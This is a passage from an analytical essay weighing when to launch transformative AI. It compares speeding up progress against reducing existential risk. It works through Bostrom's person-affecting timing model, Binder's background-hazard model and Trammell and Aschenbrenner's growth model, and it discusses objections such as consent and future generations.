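This works well if humanity's last years are among its best. But *e* is the value at the very end, so if civilisation slowly shrinks as the stars go out, its last years could be worse than ours. A permanent advancement would then be bad even if the end date is fixed.

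An advancement that eventually wears off avoids this problem. If people settle the galaxies a year earlier than they would have, but the stars still fade on the same schedule, they skip one year like the present and get an extra year at full size. The gain is the value of a year at the peak minus *n*. Ord points out that Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* was about this kind of advancement. Such an advancement is a better defence of progress than the 10% threshold because its value doesn't depend on how good the last years are or on what finally ends humanity, though it does require humanity to survive until the peak.

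### Comparing an earlier future with a safer one

Even a good advancement may be worth much less than a small reduction in existential risk. If humanity raises its chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the future rises by 1.25% (81/80 = 1.0125), as much as if every later year became 1.25% better.

If a surviving humanity lasts a million years and spends nearly all of them at a high plateau, a final year is about as good as the average year, and a present year is worth very little by comparison. Advancing progress by one year then adds about a millionth of the total value, so adding 1.25% would require advancing it by 12,500 years. Bostrom's exchange rate uses the same reasoning with a billion-year future.

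Ord thinks advancing everything by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive could make in a year. A one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival would be worth about as much as that advance, and he thinks it would be much easier to achieve.

The figure of 12,500 years overstates the value of progress, because people gain nothing by advancing beyond the start of the plateau. If humanity would reach it in 1,000 years anyway, jumping there today would add less than 1,000 plateau years, or a thousandth of the total. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.08% would do at least as much good.

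An advancement is worth more if value keeps rising. The forum essay *assumptions about the far future and cause priority* argues that value can't grow faster than the cube of time in the long run, because nobody can spread through space faster than light. With cubic growth, the final year is worth four times the average year, so an advancement of about 3,100 years would be worth as much as the extra percentage point of survival.

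Exponential growth in value would reverse this result. If value grew by 2% a year until the end, a one-year advancement would make every year 2% better, which would be worth more than the extra point. Ord doubts that value could grow like this for very long.

### If quality of life levels off

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already argued that progress has little effect on the very long run. He accepts that better technology improves people's lives and leads to still better technology, but argues that this can't go on forever. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in our galaxy would have to be about 10^140 times as valuable as all of modern society.

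Christiano expects progress to level off long before humanity ends. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth century would have had much better lives, but their distant descendants would have been no better off and not necessarily any safer. Most of the dangers that could permanently change our future come from our own inventions, so faster progress brings the dangers forward almost as quickly as it brings the means to deal with them.

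Ord replies that levelling off doesn't make an advancement worthless. If civilisation eventually fills billions of billions of worlds, even one extra year at that level is worth an enormous amount. But unlike the value of preventing extinction, the value of an advancement doesn't grow with the length of the future. The plateau is therefore a reason to think safety matters more than progress. To show that progress is harmful, Christiano would also need to show that it brings civilisation's end closer.

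### Whether an AI catastrophe would come sooner

Humans would cause an AI catastrophe, so it would probably come earlier if all progress did. But in a true advancement, safety research would also be a year ahead, so people in the running example would launch a year earlier with the same knowledge and the same 20% risk.

The chance of a failed launch makes Ord's threshold slightly harder to meet. Advancing progress still skips a present year, but it can add a final year only if the launch goes well, and the chance of that is 80%. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, the probability of a fixed end after a successful launch must be at least 12.5% instead of 10%.

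Launching AI today instead of next year differs from advancing all progress because it leaves one year less for safety work, which raises the launch risk from 18% to 20%. In a million-year future at a plateau, that extra risk loses an expected 20,000 plateau years, while the earlier launch gains less than one. An argument for advancing all progress therefore doesn't support rushing AI.

General economic growth might not advance AI safety and AI capabilities equally either. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that more people can work in parallel on unsafe AI than on safe AI, and that unsafe AI benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, faster growth would leave safety further behind capabilities.

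### Whether faster progress skips any danger

The same commenter uses Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster doesn't change how many black balls are in the urn, so on this picture people face the same total risk in less time. This reasonably describes transition risks, including the launch of transformative AI.

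State risks are different, because a society that gets through a dangerous period faster is exposed to it for less time. Suppose other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until a successful launch ends them. If all progress came a year earlier, people would avoid one year of that risk. In the million-year example, this is worth about 800 plateau years, far more than the present year they lose. But it is only a twenty-fifth of what they would lose by launching a year earlier without the extra safety work.

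*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that speeding up all sectors equally usually lowers the total risk of a man-made existential catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run. People spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and as they get richer they become willing to give up more for safety. The 2025 version adds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

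They allow for exceptions that could easily apply to AI. Faster growth can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough, or if the speed itself is dangerous. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that merely doing risky experiments sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged. But if doing experiments twice as fast more than doubles the danger per year, faster growth makes the transition riskier. This could happen if companies racing each other had no time to learn from one system's failures before building the next.

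*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) agrees with Ord that extinction is the main issue when deciding whether to speed up science. It estimates a 25% chance that experts are right about the scale of the danger, a 50% chance that new science can still affect when the danger begins, and a 50% chance that science can't get us to safety sooner. Multiplying these gives a 6.25% chance that all three hold, and the paper concludes that people should mostly pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

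That estimate is weak evidence about AI. The 50% chance that new science can still affect the danger is a guess about fundamental biology, where the discoveries that make the danger possible may already have been made. With transformative AI, much of the dangerous research is still to come, so the speed of that research is more likely to matter.

### When the area under the curve is the wrong measure

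No real policy moves everything forward equally. A new chip factory brings powerful AI closer, but it doesn't give courts or moral philosophers an extra year of experience. Ord accepts this and thinks efforts to advance progress could beat risk reduction only through such uneven effects. If advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the other parts must be worse than advancing everything. The practical question is then which kinds of progress to speed up.

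Ord also assumes that we can measure the value of each period and add the results. This works for the total view and several others, but not for someone who judges a future by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live. It also fails for someone who thinks steady improvement is better than the same years in reverse order, because both have the same sum. And the sum leaves out moral rules that aren't about value, such as a duty not to risk people's lives without their consent.

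The answer also changes if only people alive today count. Their curve ends when they die, and for most of them that depends more on their age than on humanity's level of technology. Their end date is therefore nearly fixed, and earlier progress can improve or lengthen their lives, provided it doesn't kill them.

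## Counting the cost of delay for people alive today

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that his argument for putting safety far ahead of speed doesn't work for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. If nobody alive today will live to see a vastly better world, extinction would shorten their lives by an average of about 40 years. He thought this would be a disaster on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically come first.

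But new technology might halt ageing and keep some of today's people alive for an extremely long time. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of this below about 1%. People alive today could miss out if humanity destroys itself, or if they die of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who takes the person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the dangers of haste and delay against each other.

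His 2026 working paper does this with numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day. He therefore prefers the surgery analogy to a comparison with Russian roulette, because a patient with a failing heart is still in danger if he refuses the operation, unlike a roulette player who puts the gun down.

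### Launching now or never

The paper first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

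If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how much the launch would lengthen and improve people's lives. If it added only 20 years of life, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would be 67%.

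A big enough prize can justify a 97% risk when the only alternative is to give up the prize for ever, but not necessarily when people could wait and reduce the risk. Suppose the launch risk is 95% today. Launching now gives an average of 70 more years of life, compared with 40 from never launching. But if each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by 10%, launching after 15.5 years gives an average of nearly 790 years, even after accounting for people who die in the meantime.

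### The best time to launch

Bostrom's timing model has four ingredients. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch, and at a rate of *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The launch risk today is *p*₀. It falls continuously at a rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is

*P*(*t*) = *p*₀ × exp(−*rt*).

A fall of 10% a year corresponds to *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If the launch happens at time *t*, the average person can expect to live for

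*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *P*(*t*)] / *m*₁

more years. The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

To find the best launch date, consider what happens if people wait slightly longer. Per year of waiting, the launch risk falls by *rP*, which is worth *rP* × 1,400 years of life to the average person. People also live through the waiting time itself, which is worth one year per year. But a fraction *m*₀ of them die, and each of those people loses a 1 − *P* chance of another 1,400 years. At the best launch date, the gains and losses are equal. Dividing everything by 1,400 gives

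*rP* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*),

and therefore

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Today's launch risk, *p*₀, affects how long people should wait, but not the level of risk they should accept, *P*. If the risk is already below *P*, they should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait until it falls to *P*, which takes ln(*p*₀/*P*)/*r* years.

In the running example, the acceptable risk is about 19%. The risk starts at 20%, so people should wait about eight months. If it started at 50%, they should wait 9.4 years and then launch at the same 19% risk.

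If safety work halved the risk every year, the acceptable level would be 3.4%, and people starting from 20% should wait about 2.6 years to reach it. If the risk fell by 1% a year, the acceptable level would be 69%, so they should launch at once. The acceptable level is higher when progress is slow because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

The waits are longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. For a launch that starts at 50% risk, Bostrom's table gives no wait if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years at 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50%, and 1.7 years at 90%.

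The difference between launching today and waiting eight months is too small to put much weight on. In the running example, launching today gives an average of 1,120 years of life, and waiting eight months adds less than one year. Waiting five years lowers the average only to about 1,094. So even with a death rate of 2.5%, someone with other reasons to wait a few years would lose very little life expectancy by doing so.

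Raising the figure of 1,400 years also changes the answer very little. If a successful launch let people live forever, the acceptable risk in the running example would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the best wait would shrink from eight months to five. A longer life makes it worse to die either while waiting or in a failed launch, and these two effects nearly cancel out. Lowering the figure can change the answer much more. If people could expect only 60 years after the launch, they should wait about 11 years, until the risk was down to about 6%.

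### How many people die during the wait

The death rate before the launch has a much larger effect, and 2.5% is too high for a delay of a few years. The calculations below use Bostrom's formula but are not his. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of a world population of 8.2 billion. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year.

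People can have an average of 40 years left even though only 0.75% of them die this year, because most of them are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The model gives a toddler and a 95-year-old the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, so it predicts far too many deaths in the early years. This error doesn't affect the 97% threshold, which uses only the average of 40 years. But it greatly affects timing, because the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it.

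The table shows what happens to a launch that starts at 20% risk if we replace 2.5% with 0.75%.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best launch with 2.5% dying each year | Best launch with 0.75% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once, at 20% risk | at once, at 20% risk |
| 10% | after 8 months, at 19% | after 11 years, at 6% |
| 50% | after 2.6 years, at 3.4% | after 4.4 years, at 1% |

In the running example, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. This overcorrects, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. If it stayed at 0.75% a year, they would have an average of 133 years left.

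A better assumption is that the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises as people age. If it rises by 3.8% of its current value each year, the average remaining life is 40 years, as Bostrom assumes. The best wait is then a little over eight years, and the launch risk at that point is about 8%. This curve only roughly approximates actual death rates by age, but it fits both the number of deaths today and the 40-year average, while a constant rate can fit only one.

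The death rate also changes how much a year of waiting must lower the launch risk to break even. At a death rate of 2.5%, the reduction must be about 1.95 percentage points, and at 0.75% it must be only about 0.53 points. In the running example, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two points, which is barely enough at the higher death rate and easily enough at the lower one.

Bostrom does consider lower death rates later in the paper, but as the result of a medical breakthrough. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. He calculates that they would then lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. If ordinary medicine could already give people 1,400 years, the acceptable launch risk under the formula would be zero, because a launch could add nothing to their lifespans.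 People would then have a reason to launch only if it made their lives better.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth the same as a year of life next year, and a year after the launch is no better than a year before it. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions. The table gives his results for a launch risk that falls by 10% a year and his assumed death rate of 2.5%.

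| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | wait 2.6 years | wait 11.3 years | wait 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | launch at once | wait 6.7 years | wait 11.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good after launch | launch at once | wait 4.1 years | wait 8.6 years |
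| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, some risk aversion | wait 1.1 years | wait 8.4 years | wait 12.5 years |

Discounting by itself makes people wait longer, even though on the total view it made them launch sooner. Here the years spent waiting are as good as the years after the launch, so an impatient person loses nothing by having them first. But discounting reduces the value of the long life that a launch could bring. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count for only about 33, while the 40 years people already have count for about 18. The launch then offers less than twice what they would risk for it, instead of 35 times as much.

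The 97% threshold also depends on people valuing a year of life at age 900 as much as the next year. With a 3% discount rate, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44%.

If life after the launch is much better than life now, impatience has the opposite effect, because people want the better life sooner. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, they should launch at once if the risk is below about 25%. Even an infinitely good life would raise that limit only to about 34%, because a better life also means a greater loss if the launch fails when one more year of safety work could have prevented the failure.

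The lower death rate still matters in this version, but less than before, because most of the loss from waiting now comes from impatience rather than death. If 0.75% of people die each year instead of 2.5%, the best choice at a 20% risk changes from launching at once to waiting about 2.4 years.

People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom imagines a coin flip that doubles your remaining lifespan on heads and kills you immediately on tails. Your average number of remaining years is the same either way, but few people would accept. He models this by counting each extra year for less as a life gets longer, so that *x* years are worth *x*^0.74, with the exponent taken from health economics research. In the running example, this changes the best launch time from immediately to 1.1 years from now.

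This is a mild form of caution. Someone with these preferences would accept a coin flip between immediate death and a remaining life 2.6 times as long. A 30-year-old with 50 years left, for example, would take that risk for a chance to live to 160. Many people would surely refuse, and they should want to wait longer than Bostrom's table suggests. Applying an estimate based on ordinary lifespans to lives of 1,400 years is also a stretch.

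### The old, the sick and the young

A single launch date can't suit everyone. In the running example, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch at once if the risk is below about 48%. Someone with a 0.5% chance should want to wait more than 15 years, until the risk is below 4%. These figures again come from putting different death rates into the formula, and ignore that both people will get older.

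Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose if it fails, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. Many ethical views are prioritarian, meaning they give extra weight to helping people who are badly off. He concludes that these views favor launching sooner than his main results suggest, though he doesn't calculate by how much.

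He considers the objection that the poor could have more years to wait because poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The difference in age makes the gap in remaining years much smaller, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average.

The argument is harder to apply to age, because it isn't obvious whether an 80-year-old, who has fewer years left but has already had a long life, is worse off than a ten-year-old. Bostrom rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim to more life merely because they have already lived longer. He imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at age 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a better claim to it.

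Another view is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If so, the young have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old have to gain from a successful one, and the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom replies that people undervalue extra years in old age because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

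That is a good reply to the idea of a full cup, but it doesn't settle who the worst-off people are. Bostrom identifies them by asking how people would fare without superintelligence. If we instead compare how people would end up after each possible outcome, the worst off include the small children who would die in a failed launch. A child who dies at five has had much less life than someone who dies at 80 because the launch came too late. Giving priority to the worst off could therefore be a reason for more caution.

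### Averages and unequal risks

In ordinary surgery, the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. But Bostrom's calculation adds up the years of everyone alive, so a large gain for some people can make up for the deaths of others. This is unpleasant because, as Bostrom notes in a footnote, launch risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill.

Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the surviving 4% 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would pass the now-or-never test, but hardly anyone would call it a success. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone and a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years would also pass, although there everyone at least faces the same odds.

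The model also assumes that everyone who survives gets the new medicine. If only a quarter of people did and the rest lived as they do now, a successful launch would still give an average of 380 years, and the acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice would be about 89%. But three-quarters of humanity would face that risk and get nothing in return. Bostrom says his paper does not cover questions such as which countries or individuals would benefit most.

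Governments accept some policies that harm a few people to help many others. A vaccination program may kill one person in a million through side effects, and we don't usually think this makes it wrong. But the vaccine makes almost everyone who takes it safer. Many people would not have that reason to agree to an AI launch that passes only on average.

### Children and the survival of the world

People also care about others. An old man might gain from an early launch but prefer to wait for the sake of his granddaughter, who has decades to wait for a safer one. Bostrom replies that she may want an earlier launch for his sake, so these concerns could roughly cancel out. This is plausible for relatives who are already alive.

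Bostrom's calculation leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue. When he posted the paper on a forum, a commenter objected that ordinary people want the world not to end, and that counting their own years of life doesn't capture this. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that they belong in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

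But these are wishes of people who exist now, so someone who takes the person-affecting view could count them too. Very few people want humanity to die out, so opposing wishes would not cancel them out. Suppose each person valued humanity's survival as much as 140 more years of their own life. In the running example, with a death rate of 2.5%, the best wait would grow from eight months to about 1.4 years. If they valued it as much as 1,400 more years, the best wait would be about seven years. These weights are invented, but they show that an ordinary wish for the world to continue could affect the best wait as much as correcting the death rate.

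Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned in this way. They too were going to die, so they would have had reason to bet everyone's future on even a slim chance of immortality. If enough of them had taken such bets, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a strong objection to using the person-affecting view as the only guide to policy, because it lets each generation decide whether to take a gamble that could prevent every later one from existing.

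Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, like a party in a "moral parliament" where each ethical theory gets some votes. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic offered climate policy and plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years as counterexamples. Others in the discussion noted that people are having fewer children, and that participants in a study by Schubert and colleagues didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way.

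This evidence suggests that most people care about future generations, but less than the total view requires. It doesn't show how much they should care. Voters have often ignored the interests of foreigners too, but that doesn't make those interests unimportant.

### Consent, and the danger of taking the model as advice

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for a reckless race to superintelligence. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer critics by saying that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the interests of future generations for later work, which he may never have the chance to do.

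Bostrom warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date and partly because an attempted pause could backfire. But he also sums up its practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should move quickly towards the ability to build superintelligence and then perhaps pause before full use. Readers will remember this slogan more easily than the conditions attached to it. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom said this was plausible and that he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

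Häggström was especially worried that Amodei would take the paper as encouragement to press ahead. In September 2026, Amodei instead called for a slowdown. The worry may still have been reasonable, since other powerful people could use the argument to justify what they already want to do.

Häggström also objects that the paper recommends launching immediately in some cases even if the risk is 95%. It does, but in the basic model only if the risk never falls. If safety work lowers a 95% risk by even 0.1% of its current value each year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of about 17 years. The objection is a fair criticism of the now-or-never calculation, but it makes the timing model's recommendations sound more reckless than they are.

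Häggström's argument about what people want is stronger. He suspects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to reply that such people would change their minds if they thought it through, and he isn't willing to accept that paternalism when being wrong would kill everyone. He offers no survey to support his guess, so we don't know how most people would answer, and we can't find out by calculating life expectancy.

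Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. In the surgery analogy, a competent patient can refuse the operation even if the surgeon is right that it would lengthen her life. Bostrom told a commenter with a similar worry that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can still analyse the options to help her choose. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means the calculation can't settle whether anyone may go ahead, because a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people without having asked most of them.

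Delaying transformative AI without the consent of people who are dying is different from exposing people to its risks without their consent. We usually need someone's permission to expose them to a serious new danger, but we don't need it to hold back a treatment that might kill other people. A terminally ill patient may have a right to try a dangerous drug, but not if taking it could also poison everyone in the building.

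People alive today can still count for a lot. A pure total view could accept a delay of thousands of years to remove a tiny part of the launch risk, even though everyone now living would die before the benefits arrived. A person can find that troubling without being selfish. The 62 million people who die each year have plans, and families who will miss them. On most ordinary moral views, that gives us a special reason to help people who are already here.

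In the running example, the basic model favors waiting about eight years even if we consider only people alive today, whose death rate starts at 0.75% and rises with age. Someone who takes the total view and counts a thousand years of good future should wait about 29 years. People who hold either view should therefore oppose launching today, and they would start to disagree only after about eight years, when the launch risk would have fallen from 20% to about 8%.

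## Adding other dangers and lost growth during the wait

Even someone who takes the total view has a reason to hurry, because each year of waiting is a year without the protection a successful launch could give against other existential risks. For instance, transformative AI might help people design a vaccine within days of an outbreak.

### When to stop waiting

Binder (2021) models which launch date would give humanity the best chance of a good future. The model leaves out how well people live before the launch and assumes that a successful launch ends every other existential risk.

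Let *h* be the background hazard and *P*(*t*) the launch risk after *t* years. Humanity gets through the wait with probability exp(−*ht*) and then through the launch with probability 1 − *P*(*t*). Its chance of a good future is therefore

*V*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*) × [1 − *P*(*t*)].

Now suppose people wait slightly longer. Per year of waiting, the launch risk falls by some amount *F*, and the chance of a good launch rises by the same amount. But other disasters destroy a fraction *h* of the 1 − *P* chance that people already had. Waiting helps as long as *F* is greater than *h* × (1 − *P*), so people should launch when

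*F* / (1 − *P*) = *h*.

In words, they should wait until the yearly fall in launch risk, divided by the chance of surviving the launch, equals the background hazard. If the risk falls at a steady rate *r*, then *F* = *rP*, and the rule becomes

*P* = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

This is the earlier formula for people alive today, with the background hazard replacing their death rate and no danger after a successful launch.

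In the running example, *r* is about 0.105. With Binder's illustrative hazard of 0.1% a year, people should launch after 29 years, when the risk has fallen to about 0.9%. The table shows how much the answer depends on the hazard.

| Background hazard per year | Break-even reduction for the first year | Launch risk to accept | Best wait | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.008 percentage points | 0.09% | 51 years | 99.4% |
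| 0.1% | 0.08 points | 0.9% | 29 years | 96.2% |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 8.7% | 8 years | 84.4% |

Launching today gives an 80% chance in every row. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by two points, so it is worthwhile in all three cases. Launching at once would be best only if the risk from other dangers were above about 2.6% a year.

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the early years. With a hazard of 0.1%, waiting 10 years raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 92%, and waiting 20 years raises it to nearly 96%. The best wait is 29 years, but the last nine of those years add less than one percentage point, and waiting 50 years is only about one point worse than waiting 29.

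Underestimating the hazard can lead people to wait too long, though. If they planned for 0.1% and waited 29 years, but the true figure was 1%, their chance would be 74%, lower than if they had launched today. An eight-year wait gives 84% if the hazard is 1% and 91% if it is 0.1%. Someone very unsure about the hazard can therefore be much more confident about the first eight years of waiting than about the next 20.

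The hazard also limits how long anyone should wait, however quickly safety improves. At 0.1% a year, other disasters would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity within 223 years. Waiting longer than that would be worse than accepting a 20% launch risk today, even if the later launch were perfectly safe. At 1% a year, the limit falls to 22 years.

Binder assumes that the launch removes every other danger, which may overstate the case for hurrying. If a successful launch only halved a hazard of 0.1%, the best wait in the running example would be about 36 years. If it left the hazard unchanged, as in Thorstad's constant-risk model, other dangers would be no reason to hurry.

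### How dangerous the rest of the world is

The best-supported estimate of the other dangers covers only natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species to put natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. If nature were the only other danger, the best wait in the running example would be at least 93 years. But this evidence can't be used to estimate the danger from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

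Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard from human-made risks at about 0.1% a year to match the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used to allow for extinction when choosing a discount rate for climate policy. Stern didn't get that figure by studying how humanity might die out.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a similar number. He puts the total risk over the next century at one in six, including a one-in-ten risk from AI. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or about 0.08% a year. These figures are his own judgments, and they include permanent collapse as well as extinction.

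The closeness of the two figures is weak evidence that either is right. Humans have never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, and a small change in how Ord divided the total between AI and other causes would change the remainder a lot. The choice of when to launch also depends only on the part of the hazard that a launch would remove, which nobody has estimated. The hazard may also change over time, because AI systems too weak to count as transformative could help someone build a pathogen or help others detect it.

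### Governments with more to fear

A government may care more about its own survival than humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of losing a nuclear war, and that transformative AI would end that danger, then under Binder's rule it should launch the AI once the risk of doing so falls to 8.7%. If the hazard for humanity as a whole is 0.1% a year, everyone else would want it to wait until the risk fell to 0.9%.

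Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. Suppose this government is still waiting because the launch risk is 12%. A new technique lowers the risk to 8%, and the government launches at once, although other people would have preferred it to use the technique and keep waiting.

This danger is real but narrow. Without the technique, the same government would have launched about three years later at a risk of 8.7%, so the technique makes things worse only if someone would have used those three years to stop the launch or make it much safer.

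### Growing out of danger

If the background hazard never falls, refusing to launch leads to eventual extinction. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. In Binder's model, even a very dangerous launch is therefore better than never launching.

But the hazard could fall anyway if people buy more safety as they get richer, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. A family that can barely afford food won't buy smoke alarms, but a rich family will hardly notice the cost.

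In their model, the level of technology, *A*, sets how much people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share *x* of it and gives up the rest to reduce risk, by banning dangerous processes or paying for protection. The yearly hazard is proportional to

*A*^*α* × *x*^*β*.

In their illustration, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and nobody spends anything on safety, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep consumption the same and spend all the new income on safety, *x* halves and the hazard falls to half its original level.

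At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because poor people benefit a lot from extra consumption, and the hazard rises as technology advances. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so the planner spends a growing share of income on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

How quickly it falls depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature is above 1, because otherwise the planner doesn't increase safety spending fast enough.

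Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, a curvature of 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1% today. In this simulation, the hazard rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving the whole period of danger. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would let people skip ten years of hazard, which would raise their chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

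In the running example, waiting ten years lowers the launch risk by 13 points. Even if the delay also held back every other technology by ten years, the loss in the simulation would be far smaller than 13 points.

### When faster progress is safer

Faster progress shortens the time people are exposed to state risks, dangers that add up the longer a situation lasts.

Faster growth helps only if the hazard ends up close enough to zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed, and faster growth may bring it sooner. But stopping growth while the hazard is still high also leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The danger that year might have been lower than it is now, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

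Faster progress may not reduce transition risk if the danger comes from particular steps in development, like tripwires on a floor, which running doesn't help you avoid. But people could avoid the remaining dangers by stopping, even where slowing down wouldn't help.

Faster progress is safer than this suggests if the planner responds well to danger. When several risky experiments happen at once, she has more reason to pay for protection that covers them all. A system that monitors sewage for new viruses, for example, works just as well if twice as many laboratories are operating. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, so running the experiments at the same time doesn't make that equipment cheaper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model gives too much weight to shared protection.

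Their result also assumes that everything speeds up together. In one of their examples, laws and safety methods improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology arrives faster, and the acceleration can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero.

AI fits these conditions poorly, because much of the danger comes from the launch itself and safety work may not speed up as much as capabilities do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if they discount the future in the usual way. So we can't assume that anyone will respond to faster AI progress as well as the planner does.

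Delaying AI is also different from stopping growth. If the rest of the economy grew by 2% a year, people would be about 78% richer after a 29-year wait and could afford more safety. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth involves no trade-off between consumption and safety until growth reaches the rate that minimizes total risk. This is a good argument against a general halt to technology, but a much weaker one for launching AI before people know how to control it.

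### How much risk wealth can justify

The models so far count mainly lost safety as the harm of waiting, but people also give up wealth while they wait. The economist Charles Jones (2024) studies that loss in *The AI Dilemma*, which examines when people should continue AI progress and when they should stop. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* explains the model and adds the possibility of a pause.

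In Jones's simplest example, a planner decides how many years to run AI before shutting it down for good. Consumption grows by 10% a year while AI is running and not at all afterward. Each year of running AI also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

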